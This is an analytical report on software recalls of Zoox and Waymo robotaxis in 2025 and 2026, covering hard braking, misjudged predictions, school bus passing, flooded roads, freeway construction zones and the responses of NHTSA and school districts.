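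By that time the agency had counted 367 reports of unexpected behaviour, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Gates, chains and poles account for only part of that total. The investigation also covered parked vehicles and construction zones, which neither recall addressed. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software over freeway construction zones.

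Waymo cars have continued to come into contact with gates. Waymo's *Report 30270-13090* concerns a gate in Atlanta that swung open towards a car in November 2025. In June 2026, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, was behind an SUV at closed barrier arms. The arms lifted, the SUV drove on, and Waymo's *Report 30270-15671* lists a collision with the arms.

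## Zoox's five recalls between March 2025 and July 2026

Zoox runs its driving software in two kinds of vehicle. Its test cars are Toyota SUVs with added sensors and a safety driver. Its robotaxis are pill-shaped, have no steering wheel or pedals, and can drive in either direction. The SUVs don't take riders, but the robotaxis have served the public in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

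Zoox recalled its software five times between March 2025 and July 2026. News outlets do not appear to have reported another recall by late November 2026.

| Recall | Error | Vehicles | First incident Zoox lists | Fix on all affected vehicles | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-019 | Unnecessary hard braking | 258 | 24 April 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 197 |
| 25E-029 | Overconfident prediction about a car leaving a driveway | 270 | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 9 |
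| 25E037 | Losing track of a person lying beside the vehicle | 270 | 8 May 2025 | 21 May 2025 | 13 |
| 25E090 | Unnecessary lane-line crossings near intersections | 332 | 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 115 |
| 26E044 | No response to heavy smoke | 105 | 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 25 |

### Hard braking in front of motorcycles

On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind another test car and crossed from the car's left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car.

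The Las Vegas error could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk and the car's traffic light had just turned green, according to Claims Journal (2025). Both test cars had safety drivers, who didn't prevent either crash, perhaps because they had too little time to override the braking.

Zoox took interim measures the day after each crash. It updated the SUVs on 30 July and the robotaxis on 7 November. In the meantime, it restricted the robotaxis' operation and gave extra training to safety drivers and remote assistance staff (which it calls TeleGuidance), according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).

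NHTSA had opened an investigation on 10 May 2024. Over several meetings, Zoox told the agency that neither problem had recurred after 28 April, and argued that neither was a defect because their severity and likelihood were low. Zoox decided to file a recall in March 2025, "in light of NHTSA's position".

NHTSA found more harm than Zoox's account of the two crashes suggests. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), it concluded from Zoox's hard-braking data that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. The federal order on crash reporting didn't cover one of the four, so NHTSA may have learned of it only by asking for the data. But the data showed that the update had fixed the problem, and NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March 2025.

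Zoox said that its robotaxis had never braked in either of these ways. The recall covered them anyway, because they had run similar software.

### A confident prediction about a car in a driveway

Version 24.32 corrected the hard braking, according to The BRAKE Report. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) lists the same version as defective and dates the affected software from 1 August 2024, two days after the SUVs received their braking fix. The update could have introduced a new flaw while removing an old one, though a release contains many changes and Zoox doesn't connect the two recalls.

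On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a passenger car pulling out of a commercial driveway. The software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the car stopped. The robotaxi braked hard but hit it, causing minor damage to both vehicles and no injuries, according to a Zoox blog post quoted by James (2025) in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*.

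A driver's next move is uncertain, so many prediction systems compute several possible futures and give each one a probability. A car edging out of a driveway, for example, might pull out or stop and wait. Zoox calls its software's prediction "inaccurately confident", which suggests that the software gave far too high a probability to the car pulling out.

If the other car is about to leave that space, the robotaxi can steer right and pass behind it. If the car stops, steering right takes the robotaxi towards it. Slowing down helps in both cases. If the software estimates a 95% chance that the car will leave, steering right seems reasonable, but if the true chance is 50%, the robotaxi will steer towards a stopped car half the time.

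Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem would occur only above 40 mph. It doesn't explain the threshold, but one likely reason is that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A vehicle braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 23 metres from 40 mph. At the lower speed, the robotaxi may have enough room to recover from a wrong prediction.

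Zoox's two descriptions of the other car don't quite match. Zoox wrote in its blog post that the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but in the recall report it described the defect as involving vehicles that encroach "incrementally" and "creep forward". The software has a better reason to predict that a car will keep going if it is approaching fast. Zoox may have worded the report to cover more cases than this one crash.

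Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles on the day of the collision. Two days later, once it knew about the speed threshold, it restarted them in areas where they would stay below 40 mph and kept them off the faster Las Vegas routes. All the affected vehicles had new software by 17 April. Waymo kept its service running for the month it took to correct the towed-truck flaw, but Zoox had far less to lose by stopping because it wasn't yet running a commercial service.

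### A person on the ground beside a stopped robotaxi

On 8 May 2025, a week after Zoox filed that recall, an electric scooter ran into an empty robotaxi that had braked to yield during a turn in San Francisco. The rider fell right beside the robotaxi, which then moved off without touching them. The rider had minor injuries from the collision and declined medical attention.

Zoox writes in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that the robotaxi "started to move". Its blog post, as quoted in NBC Miami's *Amazon's Zoox robotaxi unit issues second software recall in a month*, adds that the robotaxi stopped "after completing the turn", by which point it had driven away from a person lying next to it.

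The error could occur when a vehicle was about to set off or was moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, about 1 mph. If a person was lying in certain places immediately beside it, the software could stop detecting them and let the vehicle move. This was the opposite of the problem in Cruise's bus collision, where the software relied for too long on its estimate of an object it could no longer detect.

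Zoox doesn't explain why the tracking failed or where the blind spots were. A person lying against the side of a vehicle is hard to detect, as Cruise's crash in October 2023 showed.

Zoox says the risk doesn't arise at higher speeds, partly because the software is very unlikely to lose track of someone while the vehicle is moving. Zoox also cites a separate, parallel system that detects impacts. If a person is beside the vehicle because of a collision, this system alerts the TeleGuidance team, who take a closer look.

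An impact detector is a better safeguard than a second copy of the tracking software because it can work even when the tracking fails. A second copy would probably lose track of the same person in the same place. But the robotaxi still drove off after a collision had put the scooter rider on the ground.

Zoox doesn't say whether the system registered the impact. A scooter hitting a stationary vehicle might have been too gentle to detect. Or the system may have sent an alert, but Zoox says that it notifies staff, not that it holds the vehicle still, and a robotaxi can leave before anyone has looked at the camera images. Koopman made the same criticism of Cruise's car. An impact detector also can't detect someone who trips and falls beside a robotaxi without touching it.

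Carrier Management (2025) reported that the update improved the tracking of people nearby and kept vehicles from moving when someone was close. This restriction should help more than an alert because it doesn't depend on how fast a human reacts, though the software still has to detect the person. Zoox kept its driverless vehicles off the road until all of them had the update on 21 May.

### Crossing lane lines near intersections

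The lane-line recall began with a robotaxi that made a wide right turn on 26 August 2025, crossed partly into the opposing lane and briefly stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data and by 5 December had found 62 cases, about four a week, in which its vehicles crossed a line unnecessarily. None caused a collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes: vehicles wrongly labelled as double-parked, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. For example, if the software mistakes a car waiting at a red light for a double-parked one, it may plan a path around it and across the line. A late change of route is a largely separate problem, but it can also leave a vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

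Zoox had several causes to correct and took much longer than it had in the spring. An update on 7 November dealt with some of the cases, and another on 19 December addressed "additional" causes, though Zoox doesn't claim that this fixed them all. It gives no count of crossings after 19 December, and its chronology doesn't mention a pause in service. Avoiding intersections would be much harder for robotaxis than avoiding fast roads for a week.

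The driveway and tracking recalls cover software in use from August 2024, and the lane-line recall covers software in use from 13 March 2025. Zoox's vehicles were therefore apparently driving with all three flaws between 13 March and 16 April 2025. The April update corrected only one of them.

### The same flaw in SUVs and robotaxis

The four recalls up to December 2025 covered both the SUVs and the robotaxis. In the hard-braking recall, SUVs had crashed, and Zoox also recalled the robotaxis' software. In April and May 2025, robotaxis had the collisions, and the recalls also covered the SUVs. Both vehicles used the flawed software, even though the SUV is an ordinary car and the robotaxi has no front or back in the usual sense.

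Zoox tested its April 2025 correction in SUVs with safety drivers before releasing it to the robotaxis. Because the vehicles share software, Zoox could learn much more about the robotaxis from these tests than if the two ran unrelated programs. For the same reason, a problem found in an SUV may also affect the robotaxis, even if it has not yet appeared in one.

The two fleets don't always run the same software, though. In 2024, the robotaxis received the hard-braking fix more than three months after the SUVs. The danger can also differ, because a safety driver in an SUV might notice a person on the ground and keep the vehicle from moving.

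### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas reached a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. No cones blocked the road. The robotaxi drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A TeleGuidance worker guided it as it reversed, and emergency crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

Zoox said its software could already detect emergency scenes and that the update added the ability to respond to heavy smoke "in certain situations," according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The older software presumably relied on signs such as fire engines and cones, but this scene had no cones, and the smoke may have hidden the other signs.

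The robotaxi hit nothing, so the order on crash reporting might not have applied. But Zoox separately had to report the incident to NHTSA under the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which allows certain vehicles on public roads even though they don't meet all the federal standards. Zoox reported it on 25 June.

Zoox was still working on the software when it filed the first version of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) on 8 July. Until the update of 15 July, it relied on an interim remedy meant to keep robotaxis away from fires. According to the amended report, Zoox introduced this remedy after it decided on the recall on 7 July, more than two weeks after the incident. Zoox also says the incident was the only one of its kind it had experienced.

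The recall covers 105 vehicles, less than a third of the December total. The number is smaller because it includes only the robotaxis, as Transport Topics noted, whereas the earlier totals included the SUVs. Zoox again estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

Zoox doesn't say why it left the SUVs out. They may have been running a different release. Another guess is that Zoox expected their safety drivers to steer clear of smoke, which a person can see from a distance. That would be more reasonable than relying on the drivers to prevent sudden braking.

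### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, the day Zoox filed the smoke recall, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles. He described "a clear pattern" of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). He added that human drivers can face fines or jail for getting in the way of emergency crews.

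Morrison rejected in advance the defence that emergency scenes are so unusual that engineers might reasonably not have prepared for them. He wrote that they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the failures a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. This also describes the Cruise crash, in which Exponent found that nothing had malfunctioned but the design was inadequate.

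NHTSA's view and Zoox's claim that the smoke incident was unique can both be true. Thick smoke with no cones in front of it is unusual, but fires, crashes and police stops are routine in any city. If a company defines each trigger narrowly enough, almost every incident will be the first of its kind. NHTSA's broader category is more useful because a driver who has never come across a smoke-covered fire scene would still know to stay out.

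The letter is a call to action that sets no performance standard and names no company, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the obvious target. Morrison asked developers to present their solutions at meetings NHTSA would schedule by the end of July, and warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety problems.

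Zoox decided on its recall the day before Morrison's letter, although the recall looks like an immediate response to it. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* described the recall as coming directly after Morrison's demand. Zoox had also been discussing the incident with NHTSA since late June, so it may have known about the agency's wider concern. Waymo's recall over manual traffic control followed in November.

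## Waymo's school bus recall and the update that caused it

On most American roads, traffic in both directions must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them. Waymo traced this to one of its software updates and recalled 3,067 vehicles (recall 25E084).

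### An old feature and a new way of predicting

Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. For example, a car stopped in front of a city bus that is pulling away from the kerb should get out of its way. The software has to predict what the other vehicle will do, because a car only obstructs a bus that is trying to move.

The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. According to Waymo, the failure then went like this:

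1. The car detected the school bus and stopped, or began to stop.
2. The software predicted what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, intended to do.
3. From this prediction, it computed that the car might be in the way.
4. It put clearing the way ahead of staying still, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo doesn't describe the faulty predictions. Perhaps the new method was too quick to predict that a stopped bus was about to leave. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus won't leave until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so a car waiting for it has no reason to move.

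This was a regression, since Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release. But the fourth step may have been wrong before that release. Waymo says its corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. This changes the ranking of two rules, and Waymo doesn't mention going back to the old prediction method. If the old software ranked the rules the same way, the ranking did no harm until the new prediction method led the software to compute that a waiting car was blocking the bus.

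If so, Waymo chose the more robust fix, because a car that always stays still for a school bus will do so even if a later release makes the predictions wrong again. This explanation also suggests how testing could have missed the flaw. Engineers checking the August release had an obvious reason to test the new predictions, but less reason to test a feature nobody had changed. Waymo doesn't say what its tests covered.

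### Eight weeks from the first event to the last update

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first incident it knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. The flaw appeared within about a week because school buses are out every school day, whereas Cruise's bus defect took ten weeks to cause a collision because it needed a rare set of conditions.

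In October, Waymo investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses at a higher rate, and its engineers identified the cause. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November to the defect, and said there had been no collisions.

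Waymo's chronology omits the pressure from the press and NHTSA. Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while students were getting off, and a news outlet reported it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came from a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

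Waymo said that in the Atlanta case, the bus was blocking a driveway that its car was leaving and the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. A car in that position would have to infer from the bus and the children that it should wait. Waymo's explanation did not involve priority vehicles, and changing the ranking of two rules wouldn't help if the software didn't detect that the bus's signals were on.

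The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas to check its buses' stop-arm camera footage. Its drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, but the cameras had recorded several illegally passing buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

By 20 November, Austin ISD had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district demanded that the company keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned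 a recall.

Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

The district was asking for a lot, since those eight hours include both rush hours. Waymo could have chosen a narrower restriction. Koopman suggests keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or having them treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. Cruise accepted a comparable restriction in 2022, when it barred its cars from making unprotected left turns until it had new software. Waymo's chronology lists no interim remedy for the school bus defect.

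### Violations before and after the update

Austin ISD wrote that five of the 19 violations it recorded came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But Waymo was installing them in steps until 17 November, and the last violation was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software, so these violations are better evidence that Waymo's assurance was premature than that the updates failed.

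This doesn't explain the later violations. Austin had issued its 20th citation to Waymo by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In that case, the bus had flashed its red lights for nearly a minute before the car passed, a district official said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Four more violations followed between 11 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district reported another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

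Between May and mid-November 2025, Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). By late January the count was nine, according to Education Week (2026), and the district had told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo car near a stop.

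Austin's figures allow a rough test of the update. The district recorded six violations in the eight weeks after 17 November, which included about five weeks of school. The earlier average of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight. If violations happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of six or fewer would be 31% if the update had changed nothing. If it had prevented four out of five violations, the chance of six or more would be below 1%.

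So the update probably did not greatly reduce violations in Austin, at least by mid-January. The comparison would be unfair to Waymo if the company had many more cars in the city by then. The comparison may also include violations with causes that the update was not meant to fix.

It's harder to compare Waymo with human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its school buses, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. Koopman replies that Waymo had only about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations equal 12% of its fleet, compared with something like 1% for the city's human drivers. Koopman's comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should, because a robotaxi drives for much of the day and must meet far more school buses than a private car that is usually parked. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

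The district also calculated that about 98% of people cited did not get a second citation. Comparing one person with a fleet of 200 cars has the same problem here, but the two do respond to tickets differently. A person who gets a $300 ticket can start stopping for buses the next morning, while Waymo's cars will drive the same way until engineers find the cause and install a correction. Until then, every car on that release can make the same mistake.

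### A wrong answer from remote assistance

In at least one case after the update, a person told the car to go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation into the Austin violations in early 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the violation of 12 January.

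Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on a street with two through lanes in each direction. It turned on its flashing red lights and extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, only one of them a Waymo, and there were no crashes.

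The August defect doesn't appear to have caused this violation. The car stopped for the bus and stayed there until it had an answer, which is what the November correction was supposed to achieve. But the software was still partly responsible, because it needed a human to confirm that the signals were on, and a single wrong answer was enough to send the car forward.

The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. Flashing lights can look dark in a single frame of video, but that wouldn't explain why the agent missed two stop arms. If the agent made a one-off mistake, it affected one car. The problem would be more like a shared defect if a poor camera view or badly written instructions led many agents to the same wrong answer.

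In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for the criteria by which the software or remote staff could let a car pass a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the screens that the staff use.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the correction, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as stating that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA has closed its first investigation. In the new one, it will also examine what caused the later incidents.

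The query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall did. Perhaps that many of the recalled cars have since left service.

*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the opening document, reports that NHTSA has kept confidential both the total number of incidents and the number Waymo reported. The document lists eight citations from Austin, far fewer than the district's own count, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference. One guess is that the eight were issued after the update, including the six recorded between 1 December and 14 January.

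Without the total, "a majority" shows that the problem continued but not whether it became less frequent. The period after the remedy is much longer than the period when the flawed release was widely used. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 school buses in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 21 in the 50 weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have happened after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%.

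But Waymo's response to the query makes such a large fall less likely. The company said it had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If incidents stopped when citations did, all 21 of the later incidents in the example would have happened between mid-November and March, which is only about 15 weeks of school. The weekly rate would then have fallen by roughly a third. Incidents could have continued without citations, but that would be worse for Waymo in a different way.

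### Why the violations continued

The simplest explanation is that the correction was incomplete and some cars still drove on because their software calculated that they were blocking a bus. Waymo could check the cars' records for a December violation in which the software made this calculation. Finding one would show that the original defect had survived the update. The November release was supposed to keep the car stopped whatever the software predicted, so such a violation would also mean that the new ranking of the rules didn't apply in every situation.

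A second defect seems more likely, at least in many of the cases. Waymo's explanation requires a car to stop or slow down and then proceed, but Koopman says many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow. In School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, an Austin school transport official said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and also that some didn't stop at all.

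The dates also support this, since Atlanta's count begins in May 2025, before the flawed release existed. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the defect, although Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore had another cause, fell outside Waymo's count for some other reason, or hadn't yet been linked to the defect.

The second defect may be in how the software recognises a bus's signals. At a Senate hearing in early 2026, Peña said Waymo was working with Austin ISD to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi* (2026). Engineers would want such data if the cars had trouble telling whether a bus's lights were flashing, but wouldn't need it to change the ranking of two rules. The question the car sent to Michigan in January also fits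 this explanation.

If this is right, the records should include cases in which cars failed to classify a bus's signals as active, some of them on software older than the August release. Koopman speculates that the problem began when Waymo moved to a driving system that relies more on machine learning. He offers no direct evidence, and his explanation would also have to account for cases from before the August release.

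Mistakes by remote staff caused or contributed to at least one violation. To find out how many other violations they contributed to, NHTSA would need to know when each car sent a request for help, what the staff could see and how they answered. If a large share of the answers were wrong, Waymo would need to change its staff training and the questions its cars send, regardless of any changes to the driving software.

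Better reporting can't explain much of what happened in Austin. The district had been recording with the same kind of cameras since the start of the school year and reviewed the earlier footage, so it would have caught violations from before the update as well as after it. In other cities, people may have started paying attention only when the story reached the news. Waymo may also have improved its own monitoring, which would have added incidents to NHTSA's confidential total. It would help to know how often cars encountered stopped buses and how many incidents each method found.

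NHTSA asked for most of this evidence in December 2025. In its letter, the agency requested the exact software version in each incident, the reasons for the car's decisions, the times of any requests for remote assistance and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. The deadline was 20 January 2026, according to Axios. NHTSA may therefore already be able to tell some of these explanations apart, though it still lists the causes of the later incidents as a question to investigate.

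Waymo's claim about citations, if accurate, is good evidence that its cars have improved. There were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the opening of the query. Austin had been recording about one violation a week in the winter, so at that rate it alone would have recorded about 20 more. The claim is weaker evidence for districts whose buses have no cameras.

But the improvement may not have come from the recall remedy. Peña said in early 2026 that Waymo was developing further fixes and had already added some to its software. The November update may have been inadequate and a later one effective, in which case NHTSA and Waymo would both be right. The recall covers only software older than the November update, so none of the later violations involved recalled software unless a car had missed that update.

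Waymo said it would answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. If NHTSA decides the remedy was inadequate, it can press for a new or expanded recall, which might well cover software that Waymo's cars no longer run.

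## Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles as a result (recall 26E026). It filed three more recalls by the end of November, two over closed freeway lanes and one over police officers directing traffic by hand.

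### Slowing down for deep water

Waymo says the flood defect occurs only on "higher speed roadways", where a car may slow for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo doesn't explain why speed matters. One likely reason is that other drivers may hit a car that stops on a fast road, so the software may need stronger evidence of danger before it stops there.

If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, a car should stop whenever the chance that the water is deep exceeds about 1%. If a needless stop is ten times as dangerous on a fast road, the threshold there rises to about 9%. These thresholds work if the software estimates depth well, but lidar and cameras mostly register the surface of the water. If the software estimates a 5% chance of deep water when the real chance is 50%, the car will stop on a quiet street but drive into the flood on a fast road.

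Waymo's same-day restrictions on faster, flood-prone roads used weather-related controls and map changes. They didn't change what a car would do if it still reached deep water. Waymo distinguished the recalled systems from later ones by these restrictions, although the driving software was apparently the same.

The restrictions could work only if Waymo predicted which roads would flood. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Either the restrictions had missed some fast roads that flooded, or the cars' problem with water extended to slower roads, beyond what the recall describes.

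An incident on 4 April also suggests a wider problem. Another empty Waymo car got stuck in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive and had to be pulled out, Traffic Technology Today reported. Waymo's chronology starts on 20 April and doesn't mention it. Waymo may have considered it a separate problem, but if the cause was the same, the company had sixteen days' warning.

By October, Waymo said it had fixed the flood issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). But no public filing appears to describe a final remedy, so it's unclear whether the cars now stop at deep water or Waymo has gotten better at keeping them away from it.

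### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In its two freeway recalls, the company lists 24 times in 2026 that a car entered a construction zone or a closed lane.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April (Phoenix) | 1 | Review from 20 April, together with the next five |
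| 19 April (Phoenix) | 5 | Freeway restrictions until it had measures for handling closures |
| 18 May (San Francisco Bay Area) | 7 | New freeway restrictions, then a software update from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrower freeway operation from 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. The first entry was on a Saturday and the other five were on a Sunday, days when highway crews often close freeways. If a car's map shows a ramp as open, the car has to detect the temporary sign and let it override the map. For planned work, Waymo can also mark the ramp as closed before any car gets there. Its April measures included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures", which suggests that it did something like this.

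The Bay Area cars, by contrast, drove between cones into the closed lane next to them. A better list of planned closures might have kept them off that stretch of freeway, but it wouldn't have helped them recognize a lane closed by cones.

Waymo attributes the entries to software that failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave other hazards too much priority. The second fault can lead a vehicle to enter the zone even when the software has detected every cone.

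Planning software typically gives each possible path a penalty score, with a high penalty for a likely collision and lower ones for lesser problems such as crossing a line. Suppose a truck leaves a lane that is closing and merges in front of a robotaxi at 60 mph. The robotaxi can brake hard, with another car close behind it, or move into the coned lane, which looks empty. If the penalty for passing between cones is too low, the closed lane will look like the safest choice. But there may be workers on foot further along it, beyond the car's detection range.

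A rider's account fits this explanation. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their Waymo car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade said the car "started freaking out" near the merge, where cars were "all over the place", according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He also recalled construction signs and lights, and said the car accelerated. His car may have been one of the seven, though CBS doesn't give the exact date.

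Acceleration makes sense if the software hadn't detected the construction zone, because an empty closed lane looks like an open road. It makes less sense if the software had detected the zone and entered only to avoid another car. Perhaps both causes contributed, one on entry and the other afterwards.

The closed-lane recall, like Waymo's school bus recall, involved how the software ranked its goals. It put avoiding other traffic above staying out of a closed lane, while in the school bus case it put clearing the way for a bus above staying still. A car that ignored either of the higher-ranked goals would be dangerous in other situations. This makes such a flaw harder to correct than a simple detection failure, because raising the priority of one rule lowers the relative priority of others.

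### Whether the seven cars failed at one site

Waymo places all seven May entries in the "San Francisco Bay Area" and doesn't name a freeway. It calls them "events", which could mean that seven cars passed the same cones at different times or that the cars were at several sites. The risk estimate depends on which is true, because seven different sites would mean that the software often mishandled ordinary lane closures, while a single site could mean that every car that came along misread one unusual arrangement of cones.

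The dates suggest that the entries happened at a small number of sites. Of the 13 spring entries, 12 happened on two days. Entries scattered at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May would almost never cluster so closely, even allowing for the time when Waymo restricted freeway driving. Something specific to each day must have made an entry much more likely, most obviously a particular lane closure. All seven Bay Area cars also entered in the same way.

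Six Waymo cars got stuck at a single road closure in San Francisco one evening in April 2024. A Waymo car returning to its depot pulled over in a coned-off area by an on-ramp to Highway 101. Other Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it into the closed road, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first car's only other way out was the freeway, where Waymo did not yet allow driverless trips. Staff needed up to 30 minutes to clear the six cars.

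The cars on that ramp stopped and got in each other's way, and Waymo could send the rest of the fleet by other routes. But a car may drive through a freeway work zone in a minute or two. If the seven entries in May were at one site, Waymo could have prevented the later ones only by noticing the first and acting before the next car arrived. Waymo hasn't published the times of the entries, and it imposed its restrictions the following day.

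### The June update and the return to freeways

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles (recall 26E035). According to Waymo, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may already be in a zone, which limits the harm if the other changes fail to keep it out.

Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Outside the software, it introduced better ways to identify planned closures and enabled remote assistance staff to do more to help a car that had entered one.

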